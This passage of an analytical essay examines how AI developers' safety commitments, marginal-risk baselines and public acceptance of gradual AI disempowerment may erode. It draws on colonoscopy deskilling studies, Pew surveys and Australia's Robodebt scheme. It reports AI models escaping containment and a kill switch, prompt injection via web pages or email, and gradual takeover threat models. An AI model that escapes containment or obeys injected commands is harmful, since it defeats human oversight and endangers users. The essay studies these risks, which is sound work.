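| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk "would be small" | A less careful competitor can justify weaker safeguards |
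| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | The same, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security | Public models are part of the baseline |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" | Any equally capable model may keep a new one below the threshold |
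| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to "currently available tools and information" | Models that anyone can download are part of the baseline |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It looks for help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools" | Possibly part of the baseline, though Amazon's example is internet search |

Under Meta's wording, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical, because a terrorist could use either one and so neither would be essential. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

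OpenAI set the most conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a competitor. It must rigorously confirm that the competitor lacks comparable safeguards, announce that it is changing its own, and remain more protective than the competitor. Even so, every company could stay slightly more careful than the least careful developer while standards fell across the industry. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

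### Ten small increases

Suppose each new model raises risk by 10 per cent over the best one available, and a company flags any rise above 20 per cent. After n models, the risk is 1.1^n times the original risk.

| Model | Total risk | Rise over the latest model | Rise over the original baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 10% | 21% (flagged) |
| 5 | 1.61 | 10% | 61% (flagged) |
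| 10 | 2.59 | 10% | 159% (flagged) |

If developers compare each new AI model with the one before it, the rule never flags any of them, even though risk reaches 2.6 times its original level after ten models. The rule flags the second model if they compare it with the original baseline instead. In the earlier model of felt loss, the baseline moved a quarter of the way to the current level each year. Here it moves all the way with every release, so each comparison covers only one release's increase in risk.

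The rule is also sensitive to how often companies release models. It would flag a single model that raised risk by 30 per cent, but not three successive models that each raised it by about 9 per cent, although the total increase would be about the same. This can happen without anyone deliberately splitting up a release, because a company that moves from yearly to quarterly releases will make smaller changes each time.

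The numbers are invented, and companies can't measure catastrophic risk this precisely. But the problem doesn't depend on the figures, because any rule that resets its baseline after each release limits only the size of each increase in risk. Limiting the total increase requires a fixed baseline. In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses a particular risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often fit poorly with established methods and may undermine them.

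### If others have already released the same thing

The weakness of a fixed baseline is that it shows when the total risk has grown too large, but not whether withholding a particular model would help. The rule in the example flags every release from the second model on, including an eleventh model that is slightly safer than the tenth.

The case for judging models by their marginal risk is that if a terrorist can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a company that withholds an equally capable one may prevent very little harm, and its customers lose any benefit from it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has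 not yet arisen.

Williams and colleagues accept that comparing a model with a baseline is generally sensible, but they think comparing it with competitors' models is valid only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, a terrorist would have to know about the competitor's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold because different models may have complementary strengths.

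The argument is weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous health advice harms its own users whether or not a competitor's chatbot does the same, so two careless companies put more people at risk than one. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A second such model would roughly double that chance.

A company also needs to know a great deal about its competitor. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution because it had not yet determined whether the model required them. Assessing a competitor's model must be even harder, because a company can't inspect its competitor's internal tests and safeguards.

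A developer's marginal risk can also look smallest when the total risk is highest. In a discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reasons that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply offers a counterexample with three developers, each with an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If those risks are independent, the chance of a disaster is 96 per cent with any two of the developers and 99.2 per cent with all three. Each can therefore truthfully describe its marginal risk as 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

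Some courts have rejected this reasoning in other industries. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator could point out that he would have fallen ill even without working there, but in some jurisdictions all five operators would be liable.

### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

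The industry's early promises were about absolute risk. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to defining thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately reduced, "would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

Anthropic had published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The original policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds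 without equivalent safeguards, if this posed a serious risk to the world.

Anthropic's changelog records many smaller changes. In October 2024 it raised one of the maximum intervals between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its next security standard had to protect against, eight days before it first put that standard into effect. These updates also made some rules stricter, for example by adding thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

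The large change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments to act, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness. It also thought that no company alone could meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers.

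Anthropic considered the less visible option of defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected it because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. That option would have been closer to NASA's repeated waivers of its launch constraint on the O-rings.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the new policy reverses Anthropic's default for future models. Previously, Anthropic planned strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Now it plans weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards already in place.

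The July 2026 version also restricts Anthropic's use of marginal risk. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, but relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. A footnote to one of its biological thresholds gives an example of the baseline, a world with only the best models of 2023. So Anthropic can still base decisions on a moving baseline, but readers of its risk reports should be able to see the total rise in risk.

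The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, assessed nine companies in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. They also found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

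Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so another panel might have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. In Anthropic's case, the company's own documents confirm the finding.

### Did anyone fail to notice?

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparisons with competitors could erode standards. In a race to the bottom, one careless company leads the others to lower their safeguards so that they don't fall behind. In a "boiling frog" dynamic, companies make many small reductions, each reasonable by itself, and nobody notices the total. Only the second resembles creeping normality, because companies in a race may know exactly what they are giving up.

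Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment looks much more like the result of a race than of a shifting baseline. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. A week later, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* presented the change as part of a wider retreat under competitive pressure. The change was also large and made all at once, and people objected to it. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word.

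Many people seem to have overlooked the exception in the old policy. Williams and Freund point out that the exception had always made the pause commitment conditional, but that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct it. People who believed it was binding had misjudged the starting point, which is different from getting used to a decline.

The earlier, smaller changes are better candidates for creeping normality, because few people outside the field are likely to have an opinion on how often a company should repeat its tests. But Anthropic published each change with a reason, and some of the reasons are good. To show that making the changes gradually mattered, a critic would need evidence that people who accepted them one by one would have rejected them if they had been made all at once.

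Competition may not fully excuse the companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling regulation and so created the race they now blame. If he is right, they are partly responsible for the conditions that made their promises hard to keep.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, and they valued the new risk reports. They still worry that a report of unacceptable risk will cause much less alarm than a pause would have. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

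### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks AI companies are also getting used to danger. His December 2025 essay for Embrace The Red, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, applies Vaughan's theory about the *Challenger* disaster to companies that let language models take consequential actions. These models don't follow instructions reliably, and an attacker can hide commands in a web page or email that the model reads (prompt injection). Usually nothing bad happens, so companies lower their guard, he argues, and mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security. Temporary shortcuts become the new baseline, and people eventually forget why the safeguards existed.

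Rehberger is right that a clean record is poor evidence here. NASA could learn little about cold launches from warm ones, and similarly, an agent's behavior on a million harmless web pages is weak evidence of how it would respond to a page written by a skilled attacker. Past success is even less informative when attackers can learn from their failures.

However, Rehberger gives examples rather than measurements, and they don't show that anyone has forgotten the danger. He sees it as a sign of drift that companies promote agents while warning customers that the same agents could compromise their computers. But a company that gives such a warning knows about the danger and has decided to sell the product anyway. Rehberger also mentions the pressure to save money and be first, which could lead a company to make the same decision even if it hadn't got used to the risk.

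In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post about the essay, the programmer Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes economic harm that makes headlines. Other kinds of security failure gave AI companies several reasons to care in 2026.

### Stopping after a shock

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its closed environment in the summer of 2026. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the platform for sharing AI models that was the target. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model still in development. OpenAI says a model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

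OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards while the company develops such a model, whether or not it plans to release it. OpenAI therefore slowed work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones, but here the company applied the fixed threshold.

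OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training in which models used tools. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

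A month later, on 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says it has since cut off live internet access for its most advanced training and added a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

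These pauses are evidence that OpenAI had not become so used to dangerous behaviour that it carried on regardless. They are weaker evidence against Rehberger's theory, which allows for a company that relaxes while nothing goes wrong and tightens its rules after a scare. NASA also introduced reforms after *Challenger*, and later got used to foam strikes. The slowdown of Astra is more informative, because a test result triggered it before the model had done any damage. But it came soon after the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have reacted as strongly without a recent incident.

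Other commitments also became stricter, or held, in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Anthropic met a non-binding goal for testing its safeguards almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Legal requirements may make some standards harder to abandon. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the emerging rules in California and the EU.

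Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds, a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under Anthropic's current policy, meeting it requires a delay only in certain competitive situations, for example if Anthropic has a clear lead.

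On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It did this even though it had removed its commitment to pause nine months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing in November, but it could lose more by waiting once a competitor releases its next model.

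## Would acceptance come more easily if AI took over step by step?

Someone at Anthropic had the authority to pause the company's releases, but nobody has that authority over the replacement of people by AI across a whole economy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose its influence over society through this replacement, even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

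### Institutions that need people

People keep governments and markets working in their interests partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people may matter even more. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Companies need workers and customers, and most customers have money because they work. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

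If AI does most of the work, the state depends less on its citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies loses little revenue when it neglects its citizens. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might obey them. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and tends to be less responsive to its people.

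The parallel is imperfect, because votes can evidently protect people whose work the economy doesn't require. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, and pensioners everywhere have political influence although few employers need them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its workers, and pensioners live among younger people the state depends on. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people if almost all of them were in the pensioners' position.

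Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would only shift the burden, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them. Protecting people from the economy this way would require even more confidence that the state would keep acting in their interests.

### How much of this needs people to get used to it?

Much of the argument would hold even if everyone saw what was happening, because competition can push people to hand over control even when they regret it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a faster firm that doesn't, and a government that refuses to automate its defences may fear a neighbour that has.

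Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the gradual loss of control and coordinate to stop it. Their main answer is power rather than habit. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. People may also adjust before AI can do their jobs, because they expect the change rather than because they are used to it. A student who expects software to take over translation has less reason to train as a translator, so the supply of human translators may shrink early.

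In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could more easily get used to losing control where prosperity hides the loss. Incomes could rise, crime could fall and public services could improve while people made a smaller and smaller share of the important decisions. There is also no agreed measure of how far an economy or a state serves its people, so nobody can look up how far either did in 2020. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. Records begun now would at least give later generations a baseline.

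If prosperity hid the loss of control, even a newcomer who had not had time to get used to it would fail to notice. Getting used to it would probably matter more later, when people who had never run a court or a company without AI had to decide whether they wanted that control back.

### Steps that feel like improvements

The Hungarian opposition lost something when Orbán's party rewrote the constitution, so it had good reason to complain. Patients may have less reason to object when a hospital hands its appointments to an AI system, since they may be seen sooner. Nobody has broken a rule, no rival party stands to gain by objecting, and there is no election at which people have to judge all the changes together.

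Some of the protections found in politics may therefore be missing. The voters in Yeung's experiment seemed to add up the governor's harmful acts, but people would not count a faster appointment as a harm. Normalization of deviance also requires a standard to depart from, and few organisations have ever written down how many decisions people should make.

Losing influence may also cause no discomfort for a long time. Extreme weather still made people miserable after they stopped tweeting about it, but someone whose loan is approved by software in a minute feels no discomfort from the lack of an employee who could overrule it. She may discover this lack only when the software rejects her application and she wants to appeal.

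These are good reasons to expect people to accept a gradual AI takeover more readily than they accept backsliding, but weaker reasons to expect them to accept it because they have got used to it. Taking a better service is sensible, and a person offered it for the first time would probably take it too. Habit would matter if patients would have refused the whole change at the outset, for example because it ended with nobody at the hospital able to arrange an operation by hand. By then, refusing would also mean giving up the shorter waiting times, so patients could be accepting the change out of habit or because they had sensibly compared the options still available.

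### Doctors with and without AI

People can take a task back only if someone still knows how to do it. The most discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors still did some colonoscopies without the tool after it arrived, so the researchers compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. The share of unassisted procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a common growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per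 cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this a contested first signal. Patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, nor did the number of advanced adenomas.

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. The average number of adenomas found per procedure fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, though this result just missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed, so the doctors may have been missing mainly the less serious ones. Still, patients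 were not randomly assigned to the months before and after, so other differences could explain the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of doctors' skill at detecting polyps after they used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured detection by counting the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

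| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once they no longer had the tool, three of the experienced doctors did worse than at the start and three did better. This group's performance may have dropped slightly, but probably not by as much as the Polish study estimated, although the two studies measured different things. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change in this group from the first phase to the last. Some of these doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss.

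Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the tool is gone. That would look more like complacency than lost skill. An earlier eye-tracking study fits this explanation, because people's gaze moved around the screen less when AI was marking growths for them. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the tool than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

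Evidence from clinical practice is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

Experiments outside medicine show more clearly that people can learn less when AI helps them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better than other students in maths practice but worse when they later worked alone. A version of the AI designed to guide students largely prevented the harm. In another experiment, programmers with access to AI learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools less well than those without it. Neither experiment shows a lasting loss.

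*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people solving logic puzzles asked an AI for help more often when they gave up less to get it. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, but this result is hard to interpret because people who find puzzles difficult are more likely both to ask for help and to struggle without it.

Failing to learn a skill could matter more in the long run than losing one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the foundations they need to become experts. If so, a profession could lose its ability to work without AI as its older members retire. This would be a form of generational amnesia in which skills are lost as well as memories.

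Losing a skill does not always reduce control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. A skill matters for control if people need it to judge what a system is doing or to manage without the system. Zhou's hospital tried an AI tool for three months, found no significant improvement in detection and stopped using it, though the matter is still under discussion. The hospital could drop the tool easily because its doctors could still do the work.

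### Users who like what may weaken them

People may also approve of AI that leaves them with less control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs or take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. Some users asked at every turn what to write to a partner and appeared to send the answers word for word.

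Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms.

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with at least a moderate potential for harm, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, which often meant that they said they regretted what they had done.

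This pattern suggests that people still mind losing control of a decision when they recognise it, and that they accept the loss more because they fail to notice it than because they have stopped caring. It also gives developers a poor incentive, because training models only to earn users' approval could encourage conversations that users do not recognise as harmful. In the researchers' tests, however, a preference model of the kind used in training neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged the answers given in such conversations.

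Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible reason is that people grew more comfortable asking AI for personal advice as they used it more, which would be a form of acclimatisation. Another is that better models made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of the sample. The researchers could not tell why the increase happened, because they looked at conversations one at a time and could not see whether the same person deferred more over time or may have wanted to defer from the start.

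### Concern has not fallen as use has grown

If people were getting used to AI's growing role, surveys might show concern falling as use spread. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
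| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Chatbot use grew a great deal over the same period, but concern did not fall. The Pew Research Center found that by February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, 24 per cent used them daily, and the share who used ChatGPT had more than doubled since 2023.

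Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows young adults' concern still rising and their excitement dropping, while most of the increase in concern among people aged 30 and over came between 2021 and 2023. If generational amnesia were already making AI seem normal, young adults should be the first to relax, because they have the least experience of adult life without AI.

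Other surveys also find widespread unease. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys that worded their questions differently, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports a poll from September 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that month about a potential threat to human survival.

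These results are evidence against a general loss of concern, but the Pew figures are less conclusive than they look. Concern jumped and then stayed flat for three years, which could also fit the moving-baseline model even if the total loss of control kept growing. Pew also asks about the "increased use" of AI, so some people may be reacting to recent changes rather than to all the changes since 2021. The continuing rise in concern among young adults does not fit this pattern, though their baselines may not have adjusted yet.

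National averages can also hide changes in individuals' views. Regular users might have relaxed while people who avoid chatbots became more worried. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same people's views before and after they started using AI. Most of the questions are also broad enough to cover worries other than losing control, such as lost jobs and fraud. In a more relevant poll, described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control.

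Many Americans therefore seem to mind what is happening with AI even as its use grows. Some may find AI useful and still want stricter rules. Others may see no way to act on their concern. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people have little confidence in either party to manage AI. Hungarians who disliked Fidesz but saw no opposition able to win were in a similar position.

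### Would a slower change be safer?

A faster loss of control should be harder to get used to. Most adults can remember working, studying and dealing with officials before chatbots existed. In the moving-baseline model, a decline that is twice as fast feels twice as bad, unless people's baselines also move twice as fast. Baselines might move that fast if tools change so often that people stop regarding any arrangement as normal. The model also assumes that people feel the decline, but those whose services are improving may not.

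The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric power for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI models likewise affect society only after people have built useful products and changed how they work.

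They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about fifty uses of software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. One widely known tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Its developers had let it use information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would come too late to be useful.

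Narayanan and Kapoor think more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and reversible actions to having a person approve every action, because that person either approves things without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. They also think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and that this will be "a natural check against ceding too much control".

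Their argument that adoption is slow relies partly on dated figures. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Since then, daily use has become common, and Claude Code has begun using AI to review an agent's actions by default. The argument still looks stronger in medicine, where Zhou's hospital stopped using a tool that did not clearly help.

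The natural check also catches errors better than it preserves people's influence. A bank whose lending software makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers has a good business reason to stop training them, and no failure follows that would make it reconsider. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar weakness in social media, where harm is hard to trace to a particular product and market forces did not solve the problem. A loss of influence is probably at least as hard to trace to a particular product.

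Slow adoption would give courts, regulators and professions more time to respond, but it would also give people more time to get used to the change. If handing over a function takes forty years, most of the people who once did it themselves will have retired before the end. After a rapid handover, more people would remember doing the work, but they would have had less time to organise. A slower pace would therefore help only if people used the extra time to decide what they wanted to keep.

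### How Australia automated welfare debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a public function can pass to a machine in stages. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, but the record of who knew about the scheme's problem is unusually full. A royal commission that reported in 2023 obtained internal documents and questioned ministers and officials.

The function was to decide whether someone receiving benefits had been overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Officials used to investigate about 20,000 mismatches between the two a year, and they could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department divided the annual income by the number of fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one, unless they proved otherwise.

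Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then flag her as having worked while claiming benefits and owing money, although she had reported everything correctly.

| Step | Who noticed or objected | Why it continued or stopped |
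| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014–15: officials propose using averaged income to raise debts | Government lawyers advised that this did not fit the law | The scheme promised large savings, and the proposal that went to cabinet said no change in the law was needed |
| 2016: an online system takes over, and letters reach about 20,000 a week | Recipients, some staff, welfare groups, journalists and opposition politicians | Ministers defended the scheme, and each recipient had to find old payslips to disprove the debt |
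| 2017: a tribunal member rules that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The tribunal member, Terry Carney | The department did not appeal, and the unpublished ruling did not bind it in other cases |
| 2019: Deanna Amato challenges her debt in the Federal Court | Amato and her legal aid lawyers | The government conceded the case and stopped relying on averaging alone |

The court that approved a settlement in 2021 said the scheme had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The scheme ran for more than four years, but people did not get used to it, and objections became louder as it grew. The objectors lacked the power to stop it, and those with that power wanted the savings or had not seen the legal advice.

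Officials had sometimes averaged income before 2015, and defenders of the scheme cited this as a precedent. Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the government adopted the scheme, testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The commission rejected that evidence as untrue, and Morrison disputes the findings against him. A precedent can make a bad practice seem normal, but people can also cite one afterwards to justify a decision they made for other reasons.

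An AI system might meet less resistance than Robodebt did. Robodebt sent people letters demanding money they did not owe, so they noticed it at once, and anyone with a calculator could check its method. A more accurate system would wrong fewer people, so fewer would have reason to question its legality. If its reasoning were too complex to follow, the people it wronged would also find it harder to show what had gone wrong.

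On the other hand, Robodebt affected people with little money and little influence. An AI system that displaced judges, doctors or senior officials would face opponents who knew how to use the courts and the press. Errors did eventually end Robodebt, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, but through a lawsuit rather than the market, since a welfare department does not lose customers when it treats them badly.

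### What makes acceptance easier or harder

| Feature of a gradual handover to AI | Direction | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each step brings a benefit and breaks no rule | Easier, often for good reasons | Plausible argument, with no direct test |
| Lost influence causes no immediate discomfort | Easier, because people may not notice | Weak to moderate; users' ratings of conversations fit it |
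| Competitors gain by automating | Easier, even if everyone notices | Moderate; AI companies have cited competition when weakening commitments |
| Institutions depend less on people | Easier to ignore those who object | Plausible argument, with oil states as a partial parallel |
| People lose a skill or never learn it | Harder to take the task back | Moderate for short-term effects on learning; weak and conflicting for lasting loss |
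| Users like conversations that may weaken them | Easier | Moderate for the liking; no good evidence that it grows with exposure |
| Change is fast enough for adults to remember what came before | Harder, unless baselines also move faster | Weak; nobody has measured baselines for human control over AI |
| Concern remains high as use spreads | Harder, if people can act on it | Strong for public opinion as a whole; weak for changes within individuals |
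| Adoption is slow in critical fields | Both, since it allows more time to respond and more time to forget | Moderate for slow adoption up to 2025; weak for its effect on acceptance |
| Errors harm people who can identify the cause | Harder | One well-documented case, in which stopping the scheme took years |
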